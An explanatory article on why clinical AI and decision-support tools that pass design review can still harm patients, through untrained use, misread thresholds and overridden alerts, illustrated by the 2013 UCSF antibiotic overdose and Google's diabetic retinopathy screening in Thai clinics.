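# How sound clinical AI becomes unsafe in use: training, thresholds and ignored interruptions

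## What design review covers and what it leaves to live use

Clinical AI is software that finds patterns in past medical data and applies them to current patients. Hospitals use it to estimate sepsis risk from vital signs, mark suspicious areas on scans, draft notes and flag questionable prescriptions. Much of it is decision support, which gives a clinician an alert, score, flag or recommendation about a particular patient. Before live use, such a system passes a design review, consisting of the developer's validation, a regulator's clearance where needed, and the hospital's approval. A system can pass every part of this review and still harm patients, because the review examines the software, while much of the danger comes from what staff do with its output.

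Suppose a hospital uses a tool that estimates each ward patient's risk of deteriorating. At 2 a.m. an alert appears on the record of a man recovering from surgery, with a score of 68. The alert is correct, because he is developing a serious infection. The nurse who sees it joined the ward a month after the launch training and doesn't know whether 68 is a percentage, a rank or a point on some other scale. Nobody has told her whether the doctor on call sees the same alert or whether she may dismiss it herself. The man looks comfortable, she has seven other patients, and four earlier alerts that night were false alarms. She closes the window, and by morning he is in intensive care. The software would still pass every test in the design review.

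### What the review tests

Design review mainly checks accuracy on past data. The developer runs the model on the records of patients whose outcomes are already on file and compares its output with what happened. The two most important measures for an alert are sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, and positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Both depend on the threshold, the cut-off score that produces an alert, a flag or a refusal. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but usually flags more healthy ones too. A nurse looking at a single alert needs the positive predictive value, which she cannot infer from a high sensitivity.

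The review also covers intended use, a written statement of which patients the tool is for, who should operate it and which decision it supports. A regulator judges the evidence against that statement. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* looked at 691 devices and found no reported results of a safety assessment for 496 of them (71.8%). Manufacturers named user error as a possible risk for only 30 (4.3%). These figures measure only what manufacturers disclosed, and some will have done work they did not report, but a hospital that wants to know how people might misuse a tool will often find nothing in print.

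Usability testing comes closest to examining the nurse's problem. The developer asks intended users to carry out set tasks on the interface, normally in a simulated setting and after some instruction. This can reveal a button that users can't find or a color they misread. But the participants have only one case in front of them, know they are being watched, and have just had the score explained to them.

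Before approving a tool, a hospital may run it in shadow mode, which means using it on live patients but hiding its output from the clinicians treating them. This is a good check on whether the tool is as accurate for local patients as it was in the developer's data. It cannot show how staff respond to alerts, because they do not see any.

### Assumptions about users, staffing and workflow

Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, imagine a company visiting a hospital to sell a tool that spots deteriorating patients. The company offers published evidence that the model matches or exceeds clinicians, a regulatory approval, a list of hospitals already using it and a promise that clinicians will make the final decision. Habli and his co-authors think this pitch addresses whether the technology is safe, when the hospital needs to know whether its own use of the technology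 will be safe. A CE mark, the European sign of conformity, does not settle that, because safety depends on how the system fits the clinical workflow. They point out that older, non-AI systems already identify many deteriorating patients, but clinicians do not always escalate treatment in response. If the delay is in the response, a more accurate detector may change very little.

Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), who include two of the same researchers, observe in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* that developers and evaluators concentrate on the accuracy of the algorithm, the quality of the data and possible bias in it, and leave out trust, workload, working practices and the erosion of skills. They interviewed 26 people (patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators) about an AI-controlled infusion pump in intensive care.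 Some assumed that a technology already in use must be safe. If staff reason the same way, approval may lead them to check the technology less, even though the approval depends on their checking it.

For the ward in the example, the design review assumes that users know what the score measures, including those who arrived after launch day. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, warns in an issue brief that clinicians may in practice be given new AI tools with minimal explanation or training. The review also assumes that somebody is free to respond at two in the morning, and that the person who gets the alert can act on it. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, note that a hospital can successfully connect a tool to its records and get no clinical benefit if responsibility is unclear, the output comes too late or no feasible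 action follows. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, argue that a technically correct recommendation can even cause harm, for instance when its threshold sends more patients to a referral service than the service can absorb, or when clinicians are expected to check it without the time or authority to do so.

No design review can test a tool on every ward. A developer cannot know how many nurses a particular hospital will have on duty next winter, so it has to make assumptions about the user. The hospital is responsible, partly by law, for checking those assumptions against its own wards, but a hospital that takes regulatory approval as proof of safety may never do so. Habli and colleagues write that companies tend to build the tool in isolation and then add a clinician at the end as a "bolt-on" safeguard. That clinician must either recheck every case, which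 uses up much of the time the tool was meant to save, or largely trust the tool.

### Three failures in use

*Untrained use* means that the person using the tool has not learned what it measures, where it goes wrong or what they may do with its output. This often leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough independent checking. A clinician who does not know which conditions a tool can detect may take a missing alert as reassurance even about conditions it cannot detect.

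*A misread threshold* is a mistake about what the cut-off means. A doctor may treat a flag as a diagnosis, even though the developer deliberately set the threshold low to miss as few cases as possible. A manager may adopt a cut-off that suited a different hospital's patients, or one that suited screening rather than treatment. In each case, the decision can be wrong even if the score is accurate.

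*An ignored interruption* occurs when a warning or block appears and the user treats it as an obstacle to the task. An override is a user's decision to proceed against an alert or recommendation. Overrides are often right, since clinicians can see and ask things that the software can't, and a ward with no overrides at all would also be worrying. They become dangerous with alert fatigue, the decline in attention to alerts when many of them are false or unhelpful. Users then override by reflex and dismiss useful alerts along with the rest. Some designers respond with a hard stop, which blocks the action until the user meets a set condition. A hard stop is more difficult to ignore, but a hurried user can meet its condition without thinking about the reason for it.

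These failures make one another worse, and the night nurse's case involved all of them. A low threshold produced the four fruitless alerts, which wore down her attention. Without training, she couldn't tell whether four fruitless alerts in a night was normal for the tool or a sign that something had broken.

Failures in use differ from three better-known problems: faulty models, biased data and drift. A faulty model gives wrong answers even about the kind of patient its developer built it for. Biased data misrepresent some patients from the start. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an algorithm that used healthcare spending as a stand-in for medical need and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. Drift is a loss of accuracy as patients, treatments or record-keeping change. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite a model in national use at the US Veterans Health Administration whose positive predictive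 value fell over time. A rough test for separating these problems from failures in use is to ask whether the patient would still have come to harm if the output had been correct. If so, the fault lies in the use; otherwise, it lies in the model or its data. The test does not always give a clear answer, because when a model makes an error that a trained clinician would have caught, both the model and its use have failed.

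Two safeguards apply directly to failures in use, and the nurse had neither. A human review point is a fixed step in the workflow at which a named person must judge the output before it affects care. This requires more of a hospital than the usual statement that clinicians remain responsible. Role clarity means that everyone involved knows who responds to an output, who may override it and who is accountable.

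### How often these failures come to light

Nobody knows how often failures in use harm patients. ECRI (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates hazards in medical technology, notes that the United States has no central, healthcare-specific system for tracking how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach a patient. It surveyed 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about eleven people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

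A sample of that size cannot yield a rate, and ECRI published the figures alongside an appeal for hospitals to send it more reports. The most telling figure may be the 35% who could not say whether they had encountered an error, since most respondents are responsible for knowing about errors in their own institutions. The survey also covered only wrong outputs, so it would have missed a correct alert that a nurse closed.

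The FDA collects safety reports on medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and clinicians and patients may also submit reports. A 2023 analysis examined 266 reports that the FDA received about machine-learning devices between January 2015 and October 2021. Two researchers read each report independently, then agreed on whether the main cause was technical (a "device problem") or lay with human factors (a "use problem"). They based this on the root cause the reporter identified or, if there was none, the most significant factor leading up to the event.

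Device problems made up 93% of the reports (248) and use problems 7% (18), but use problems were about 4.2 times as likely to involve patient harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Ten of the 18 use problems (56%) involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%).

Neither half of that result is strong evidence on its own. A single mammography device accounts for 184 of the 266 reports, many of them about machinery that moved, jammed or lost power, so the 93% reflects hardware problems more than algorithm problems. The ratio of 4.2 is based on only 18 events, and the reporting rules may inflate it. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that could cause serious harm even if nobody was hurt, but they may not have to report a user's misunderstanding of a working device if the patient was unharmed. The database would then include use problems mainly when patients were harmed.

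Five of the reports came from people who had used a home heart monitor during a heart attack and received the reading "normal sinus rhythm". The monitor detects rhythm disturbances and cannot detect a heart attack, which can leave the rhythm normal, so the reading may well have been accurate. At least one of the five put off going to hospital because of it. In another case, someone planning radiotherapy from home, apparently on a laptop with a small screen, moved the target area with an accidental click. Human review and approval of the plan did not catch the mistake, and the patient's first treatment went to the wrong place.

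The monitor's manufacturer attributed these cases to user error and pointed to the labeling, which says that the product does not detect heart attacks. It was probably right that the monitor had not malfunctioned. But it could have foreseen that a frightened person with chest pain would want to know whether to call an ambulance. Calling an event a failure in use identifies the stage at which it went wrong, but leaves open whether the user, the hospital or the designer was best placed to prevent it. One maker of radiotherapy software did respond to reports of this kind by saying that it would consider changes to make similar errors less likely.

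Later work on the FDA's records has mostly shown how few conclusions they can support. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 cleared devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home glucose monitor, account for most of the reports. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. Two reports were labelled "death", and in both the family member who called had not blamed the device. The database sorts events into malfunction, injury and death, so a nurse's misunderstanding of a score fits no category until someone is hurt.

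Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Thirty-one devices had earlier safety reports or notices about usage, meaning roughly that people had not used the product as its manufacturer expected. Twelve of those 31 were recalled, compared with 31 of the other 872. After adjustment for other characteristics, usage problems were associated with 3.33 times the hazard of recall, but the 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, which is consistent with anything from no association to a very large one. According to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of 950 devices found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, with about 43% of the recalls in the first year after authorization. Many of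 the problems that lead to a recall, whatever their cause, therefore surface soon after the review ends.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin stress that all of these counts lack a denominator. Nobody records how many times clinicians used a device without incident, so the counts cannot be converted into rates. AHRQ cautions that hospitals' internal systems may miss AI-related events unless someone adapts them. An ignored alert is especially hard to find afterward because it looks like an ordinary delay in diagnosis in the patient's notes, and investigators have to think to ask whether the software had flagged the patient.

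Published research could make up for this by measuring what clinicians do with AI output, but it seldom has. Xu and colleagues searched five databases for work from January 2017 to April 2026, found 43,394 records and charted 275 in detail. Only 13 of the 275 (4.7%) reported verified workflow or process metrics, such as how often clinicians accepted alerts, how often they overrode them or how long they took to act. Another 249 described a real-world or deployment context but reported no such metrics.

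The 4.7% is a rough figure. Of the 275 records, 169 were reviews, and the coding relied mainly on titles, abstracts and metadata, so it will have missed measurements that appear only in the full text. Yet even if all 13 records with such measurements were among the 106 primary studies, they would make up only about one in eight. The selection rules also favored records that mentioned prospective evaluation or deployment, where these measurements would be most likely to appear. Without them, as Xu and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell a failure of the model from a failure of the interface, the rollout or the clinical pathway for acting on the output. Most knowledge of failures in use therefore comes from step-by-step reconstructions of single incidents and from the few studies in which researchers observed staff at work.

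## A 2013 antibiotic overdose: alerts clicked through at each step

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy came to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. He had NEMO deficiency syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections and bowel trouble, and his evening medicines included Septra, a common antibiotic. The correct dose was one pill, according to UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015). A nurse gave him 38½ pills, which most retellings round up to 39. Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician who studies patient safety, sat in on the hospital's investigation, interviewed the people involved and told the story in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

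The case involved no AI. The hospital's electronic record calculated doses by fixed rules and displayed a warning when a dose was too high. The warnings were correct, but two trained people dismissed them. This makes the case a clear example of a failure in use, since the harm can't be attributed to a mistaken prediction.

### From the order screen to the bedside

Doctors often prescribe for children by weight, so an order screen has to offer milligrams per kilogram as well as plain milligrams. In her book review, *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, Salber explains how the two units got mixed up. A pharmacist had asked the resident, a doctor still in specialist training, to change her original order so that the dose would come to 160 mg. The hospital had set the system to keep the unit the prescriber had last used, which was milligrams per kilogram. She typed 160,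 meaning the whole dose, and the system recorded 160 mg for every kilogram of the boy's weight. The resulting order was for 38½ tablets of 160 mg, or about 6,160 mg, which implies that he weighed about 38.5 kg.

At this point the software had only done a multiplication, and the result was correct. The doctor assumed that the box meant milligrams. *The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015), a surgeon's blog post on the case, recounts that the hospital's own analysis later faulted the ordering program as too complex. Other hospitals had similar trouble. Stanford Health Care's *Double Check the Med Dose/Concentration* (2014) warned that hurried doctors had picked the first dose or concentration on the screen without noticing the others. It advised asking the pharmacist or looking the drug up, which helps only a doctor who already has a doubt.

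The next safeguard was an alert that checked the size of the dose. It worked, and an overdose warning appeared on the doctor's screen, but she clicked out of it. She had just entered the number the pharmacist wanted, so the warning may well have looked like one more false alarm. She also presumably knew that a pharmacist would see the order next.

UCSF did not let any order go straight from a doctor to a nurse. O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book, explains that the pediatric pharmacist had to sign off on every medication order for the children's wards. He also got an alert and clicked out of it. If he was the pharmacist who had asked for the correction, as Salber's account suggests, he was expecting to see 160, which was the number he saw. The hospital's analysis found that the small satellite pharmacy where he worked was too busy and too prone to distraction.

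A robot then packed the pills. O'Reilly's *The Robot*, another chapter of the book, describes how technicians in the satellite pharmacy read each label and gathered the medicine by hand, but this order went to the robot. It could count accurately but had no check on whether the count made sense. Skeptical Scalpel thinks a pharmacist counting out 38½ tablets twenty years earlier would probably have questioned the order. That is a guess, though a reasonable one. Skeptical Scalpel also acknowledges in the same post that the old paper process could take up to 50 steps and had its own errors from bad handwriting and copying.

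The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a ward she didn't know. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought the dose was large and considered asking the head nurse, but didn't because the head nurse was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the screen confirmed 39 pills as the correct dose. She still wondered whether the boy was in a research program, but the scan "was enough for her to go ahead," as Wachter put it in WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*. A barcode check compares the medicine in the nurse's hand with the order on file, so it catches the wrong drug or the wrong patient but confirms any mistake already in the order.

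The boy might have objected, but his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so he swallowed them all. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that he later felt anxious, mildly confused and "numb all over". He then had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing. Wachter attributes his recovery to luck in the choice of drug.

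In *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (Perna, 2015), Wachter explains that the nurse assumed an order could reach her only after passing through a robust safety system. He also connects the case to the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes in it and harm gets through when the holes line up. If three safeguards each miss one bad order in ten and fail independently, only one bad order in a thousand gets past all three. But if the second and third people relax because the first has approved the order, the share that gets through can rise toward one in ten. At UCSF each approval made the next person less suspicious, and the barcode check added no independent information because it drew on the same faulty order.

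### Why dismissing alerts becomes a habit

In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter says that doctors at UCSF received 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and pharmacists received 160,000. The pharmacists' alerts averaged one every 16 seconds, day and night. Monitors in the intensive care units added another 2.5 million alerts a month. These are round numbers from a talk, but even if they are much too high, no one could have given each alert serious thought.

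Most alerts clinicians see do not help them. KFF Health News' *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders* gives the example of a system that flags every painkiller prescription, including those for patients who have just had major surgery. Another alert might describe a risk that matters for an elderly woman when the patient is a man in his twenties. Each alert interrupts another task and takes a few seconds to read and close. If 19 alerts in 20 make no difference to the patient, a doctor who closes every alert unread will be right 95% of the time and finish her work sooner, and she will rarely find out which alert mattered. False sepsis alerts make clinicians less attentive in the same way.

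Appearance also matters, because when a hospital uses the same kind of box for a trivial interaction and a 38-fold overdose, a user can tell them apart only by reading both, and she is already in the habit of not reading them. Some warnings can be dismissed with barely a glance. ISMP's *Small Effort, Big Payoff… Automated Maximum Dose Alerts with Hard Stops* describes the death of a patient who received conventional amphotericin B, an antifungal drug, at more than three times the recommended maximum. A warning to verify the dose had appeared, but it required no acknowledgment and vanished when the prescriber pressed the Enter key. The pharmacist also missed the error, and the patient's heart stopped within three hours of the dose.

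Wachter mainly objects that designers have treated dismissed alerts as harmless, when in his view every unnecessary alert adds to alert fatigue. In PSNet's *New Insights Safety and Health IT*, an interview on the US government's patient safety site, he mentions a study that attributed 6% of about 100,000 reported medication errors to technology, and says this is probably an underestimate. If a doctor ignores a correct alert after seeing 57 others that day, Wachter would attribute the resulting harm to technology, but the person filing the report may well blame the doctor.

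### How often clinicians override drug alerts

KFF Health News quotes a researcher who says that clinicians ignore safety notifications between 49% and 96% of the time, and PSNet also gives 96% as the upper end of reported override rates. A range that wide covers different kinds of alerts in different hospitals, so it doesn't give a typical rate, but it shows that overriding alerts is normal, at least for some systems.

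The newest evidence is *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Ismail, Sauriasari and colleagues, 2026), a review of 20 randomized trials of decision support for patients who had kidney disease or were at risk of prescribing errors related to it. Clinicians' compliance with the advice ranged from 17% to 74%. The reasons for low compliance included alert fatigue, lack of time, and confusion about what the system did and how to override it. Subtracting compliance from 100% doesn't give the override rate, because clinicians can fail to follow advice without formally rejecting it. Compliance also overstates how much the software changes, because clinicians sometimes act in line with the advice without seeing it. In one American trial in the review, clinicians with the tool did so in 49.9% of cases, compared with 34.6% for clinicians without it, so the tool accounted for roughly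 15 percentage points.

None of these rates separates justified overrides from unsafe ones. An override is justified when the clinician knows something the rule leaves out, such as a recent operation, or has weighed the risk and arranged to watch for it. It is unsafe when the warning applies to the patient and the clinician has no good reason to go on. Telling them apart requires examining the patients. PSNet summarizes a project that did roughly this, using an algorithm to search for antibiotic overdoses. The investigators linked overridden alerts to dosing errors, and many of the overdoses reached patients and caused symptoms. The UCSF overdose was extremely large, but it was not the only one linked to overridden alerts.

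Alerts can be useful even when they are often overridden. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of alerts shown to pharmacists, covers five studies, all with positive results. In a randomized trial of alerts that checked prescriptions against laboratory results, 33% of 3,639 patient-drug combinations were inappropriate in the group with alerts, compared with 49% of 3,796 in the usual-care group. In a before-and-after study, which is weaker evidence, pharmacists dispensed dangerously interacting pairs of drugs 14.7 times per 10,000 prescriptions after the alerts began, down from 21.3. These reductions are large enough to matter, but many errors remained.

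### When a user cannot ignore the interruption

The obvious response to the UCSF overdose is a hard stop, which ISMP, a medication safety organization, argues for at maximum doses. If the electronic record had blocked the 6,160 mg order, the doctor would have had to look at the units, and the order would never have reached the pharmacist.

A 2010 trial by Strom and colleagues tested an alert that was close to a hard stop for a different problem. The alert was meant to keep doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (the generic name for Septra), because the combination can cause serious bleeding. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, describes the trial as an exception to a mostly favorable record because the alert caused clinically important delays for four patients who needed treatment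 immediately. Those delays don't show whether the alert did more harm than good overall, which also depends on how many bleeds it prevented, and prevented bleeds don't appear in patients' notes. But an alert that doctors could have dismissed in a second would not have caused the delays.

The reason is the drug pair. *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin* examined every prescription dispensed in Sweden over four months and found that prescribers largely avoid combining warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers but rarely avoid combining it with sulfamethoxazole. They may not know about the interaction, or they may know and decide that the patient needs both drugs. An alert helps doctors who don't know about the interaction, but a hard stop also obstructs those who have already considered it.

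A fairly clear test for a hard stop is the alert's positive predictive value, meaning the share of flagged orders that really are wrong. Nobody needs 38½ tablets of Septra at once, so a block at that level would almost never stop a correct order. Some patients do need warfarin and Septra together, so a block on the pair will sometimes stop the right treatment, and this does more harm the more urgent the case is and the longer it takes to find someone who can lift the block. Some medication safety specialists therefore recommend a "catastrophic" dose limit, set well above the normal maximum, to force a pause before a massive overdose.

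Even then, the hospital has to choose the limit. A limit of five times the usual maximum would easily have caught the UCSF order but missed the fatal amphotericin dose, which was a little over three times the maximum and would have been appropriate for a different formulation of the drug. A limit low enough to catch that dose would also block some unusual prescriptions that specialists have good reason to write.

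Alerts that users can ignore may also do harm when users obey them too readily. The review that describes the warfarin alert includes a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic use in heart surgery. *Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals* describes an alert that significantly reduced inappropriate prescribing, but warns that it may also lead clinicians to abandon appropriate prescriptions. A more forceful interruption increases this risk because dropping the prescription becomes the quickest way to finish the task.

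### Fewer alerts, and some louder than others

Wachter proposes going through the alerts one at a time and removing any that people always dismiss. Hospitals can also switch off warnings about doses that are too low, or raise the limit at which a high dose triggers a warning. This is slow, and the override rate alone is a poor guide because staff may be dismissing an alert they ought to read. Investigators in the antibiotic project that PSNet describes had better evidence because they could see which overridden alerts had preceded actual overdoses. They used this to eliminate some of the useless alerts.

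Another approach is to combine signals before interrupting anyone. Wachter's example is a child in intensive care who sets off a heart-rate alarm by brushing his teeth. The heart monitor registers 200 beats a minute, but his blood pressure doesn't change. That combination is physiologically impossible, so a system that checked both readings could suppress the alarm.

Grading keeps the minor alerts but makes the serious ones look different and harder to dismiss. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed research on grading and on sending certain alerts to pharmacists instead of doctors. AI Consult, a language-model tool used in Kenyan clinics, grades its output using red alerts. Redirecting alerts could be a problem at a hospital like UCSF, where pharmacists already received more than five times as many as doctors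 did. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan tried something between a pop-up and a hard stop, requiring physicians to enter a password to override an alert. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied this system in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. Entering a password takes longer than clicking and still lets an urgent order through, but it can become a habit too.

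Recent trials offer hospitals limited help in choosing among these designs. Ismail and colleagues pooled four trials and found that decision support made appropriate dosing for patients with kidney disease 1.76 times as likely (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.74). But the results varied greatly between trials, and the expected range in a new setting is 0.75 to 4.14, so a hospital that installs such a system could see appropriate dosing become about four times as likely or somewhat less likely. Most of the evidence also concerns alerts that interrupt the doctor during ordering, so it can't show whether quieter or graded designs work better.

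Wachter found a more thorough way of designing warnings at Boeing. He told UCSF that pilots there spend thousands of hours testing a new cockpit while the engineers sit behind them and watch. He also wants hospitals to help staff feel able to act when they doubt something the software has accepted. In *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015), he calls for a "stop the line" culture, in which anyone who is unsure can halt the process without being penalized. At UCSF, the nurse had noticed that the dose was strange before she scanned anything, and a short conversation with the head nurse might have been enough to prevent the overdose.

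## Retinal screening in Thailand: nurses, cameras and rejected images

Nurses in 11 Thai clinics used Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, though early treatment can prevent this. Staff at UCSF could close a warning and carry on with the order, but when Google's software rejected a photograph, the nurses could not override it and had no result to give the patient.

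### The system and the clinics it joined

The system analyzes fundus photographs, pictures of the retina that a nurse takes through the patient's pupil. It grades each one on a five-step scale: no disease, mild, moderate, severe, and proliferative (the most advanced stage). It also checks for diabetic macular edema, swelling in the part of the retina that handles detailed vision.

The system did very well in early tests. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first ones, in 2016. With the threshold set to favor sensitivity, the system caught 97.5% of cases needing referral in a set of American photographs and 96.1% in a French set. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly passed, was above 93% in both. It later caught 96.9% of moderate or worse cases in past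 photographs from Thailand. Google's sister company Verily obtained a CE mark for the system in 2018, according to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*.

The 2016 figures give little indication of how often a busy clinic can take a photograph good enough to read. *Replication study* (2018), an attempt by other researchers to reproduce the work, notes that ophthalmologists had graded the quality of all the images Google used for training and testing.

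Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that the country has only about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million patients. *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* cites a 2017 report that put screening coverage at about 50%.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how screening worked before the system arrived. A nurse took the photographs and made a first assessment. If the images looked normal, she usually emailed them to an ophthalmologist in a batch covering several weeks, and the results came back one to two weeks later. If they looked abnormal, some nurses sent them by instant message and heard back within days, occasionally within hours. MIT Technology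 Review gives a total wait of up to 10 weeks. Most nurses felt able to recognize the disease but not to judge how severe it was. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one said.

Nurses hoped to learn from the system's readings and to use them as evidence with doctors who dismissed their assessments. One nurse said, "They don't believe us." The nurses weren't hostile to the technology, so resistance to AI is a poor explanation for what followed.

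### A quality check meets the clinic

The Google researchers visited the clinics regularly over eight months. Beede (2020) explains in a post about the project, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, that they interviewed nurses and watched them carry out screenings in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, while a parallel study measured the system's accuracy.

The system has two thresholds. A quality model decides whether a photograph is good enough to read, and a disease model then grades those that pass. Brant and colleagues explain that Google set the quality threshold to protect the accuracy of the disease model. This is sensible, because a blur or a dark patch can hide signs of the disease, and a patient wrongly given the all-clear could lose her sight. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a 2025 Indian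 study, describes a different system that made the opposite error and rejected too few photographs. Human graders could not read the photographs of 50 eyes, 21 of which had cataracts, but the software rejected only four and graded the rest.

In Thailand, Google's system rejected more than a fifth of the images. MIT Technology Review reports that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The share of patients with a rejected image may have been higher. If nurses took one photograph of each eye, a 21% rejection rate would affect between 21% and 42% of patients, depending on how often both of a patient's images were rejected.

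The system processed photographs on remote servers, so the internet connection caused further delay. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* gives an upload time of 60 to 90 seconds per image. One nurse said her clinic had managed only 10 patients in its first two hours. Two uploads per patient would have taken half an hour at most, so outages, repeat photographs and the ordinary work of the clinic presumably took up the rest.

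The original protocol automatically referred any patient with an unreadable photograph to an ophthalmologist. That meant traveling to another clinic on another day, which is a serious burden for someone without a car or paid leave. Nurses found this particularly frustrating when they thought the rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. They sometimes retook the photograph, or edited it in the hope that the system would accept it. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because of the hardship a referral might cause.

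Like the UCSF doctor, these nurses treated a safety interruption as an obstacle, but they had thought about it and were trying to protect their patients. Their workarounds still carried risks. Brightening a photograph may get it past the quality check without restoring the detail needed to detect disease, and a patient who stays out of the study to avoid a referral also gives up a quick result.

The Indian data offer some evidence on whether the nurses were right about the rejected photographs. Brant and colleagues had ophthalmologists grade 4,537 images from clinics that used Google's system. The system rejected 947 of them (20.9%) as too poor to grade for retinopathy, while the ophthalmologists rejected only 596 (13.1%). Specialists could therefore read at least 351 (37%) of the photographs the system rejected. The nurses' complaint was probably justified in many cases, but up to 63% of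 the rejected photographs may have been unreadable even to specialists. A nurse without specialist training would also find it harder to tell which photographs were readable.

### What training could fix

Training can improve the photographs. Operators can learn to focus and align the camera, recognize a poor picture before uploading it, and stop after a reasonable number of attempts.

A nurse can also learn that "ungradable" means the software cannot judge the photograph, so the result neither indicates disease nor rules it out. If she knows this, she is less likely to frighten a patient or send him home with a false all-clear, and she can explain the referral properly. Telling patients before the screening that a poor photograph may mean a second visit lets them plan for it, and they may otherwise conclude from the referral that something is wrong with their eyes.

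But training can't fix the causes that lay beyond the nurses' control, such as slow internet connections, too little time with each patient, and cataracts. In the Indian sample, 32.5% of patients over 60 had ungradable photographs, compared with 14.9% of younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest that this is because the eye becomes cloudier with age and the pupil may not open fully. Their clinics took up to three photographs of each eye and, if none was usable, gave the patient drops to widen the pupils. This requires drops and time as well as a trained operator.

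Brant and colleagues say that each institution could also, in principle, set its own threshold for image quality. A clinic far from any specialist could then accept imperfect photographs that a clinic next door to an eye hospital would reject, but it would also produce more readings from photographs that hide disease.

Beede explains that Google's team amended the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable photograph alongside the patient's medical records, and the patient no longer automatically had to travel. This added human review where the system was weakest, without loosening the quality threshold. Reviewing a photograph uses specialists' time, which is scarce in Thailand, but much less of it than examining a patient in person.

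MIT Technology Review mentions another proposal: training nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases. This would work only if the clinic also let them overrule the system when it rejected an image. Otherwise they would recognize more unnecessary referrals but still be unable to prevent them. Google later held design workshops where nurses, camera operators and retinal specialists planned the workflow for future sites, which gave staff some say in the rules they would work under.

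### The 2022 evaluation

The larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022), measured how well the system performed during patient visits at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. It included 7,651 patients from the national diabetes registry who were due for screening and had no earlier diagnosis of advanced disease. The system immediately gave its reading and referral recommendation. Regional retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure, and a separate panel of specialists supplied the reference diagnosis.

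The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4% (95% confidence interval 87.1 to 95.0), compared with 84.8% (79.4 to 90.0) for the regional specialists. So for every 100 patients with such disease, the system would have caught about six or seven more than the specialists who were checking it. Specificity was almost identical, at 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists.

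If a clinic refers every patient whom the system or the specialist flags, adding the specialist can only increase the number of cases it catches. But if the specialist's reading replaces the system's, sensitivity falls from 91.4% to 84.8%. A hospital that adds a reviewer therefore has to decide what to do when the reviewer and the system disagree, and that decision matters more than whether it has a reviewer.

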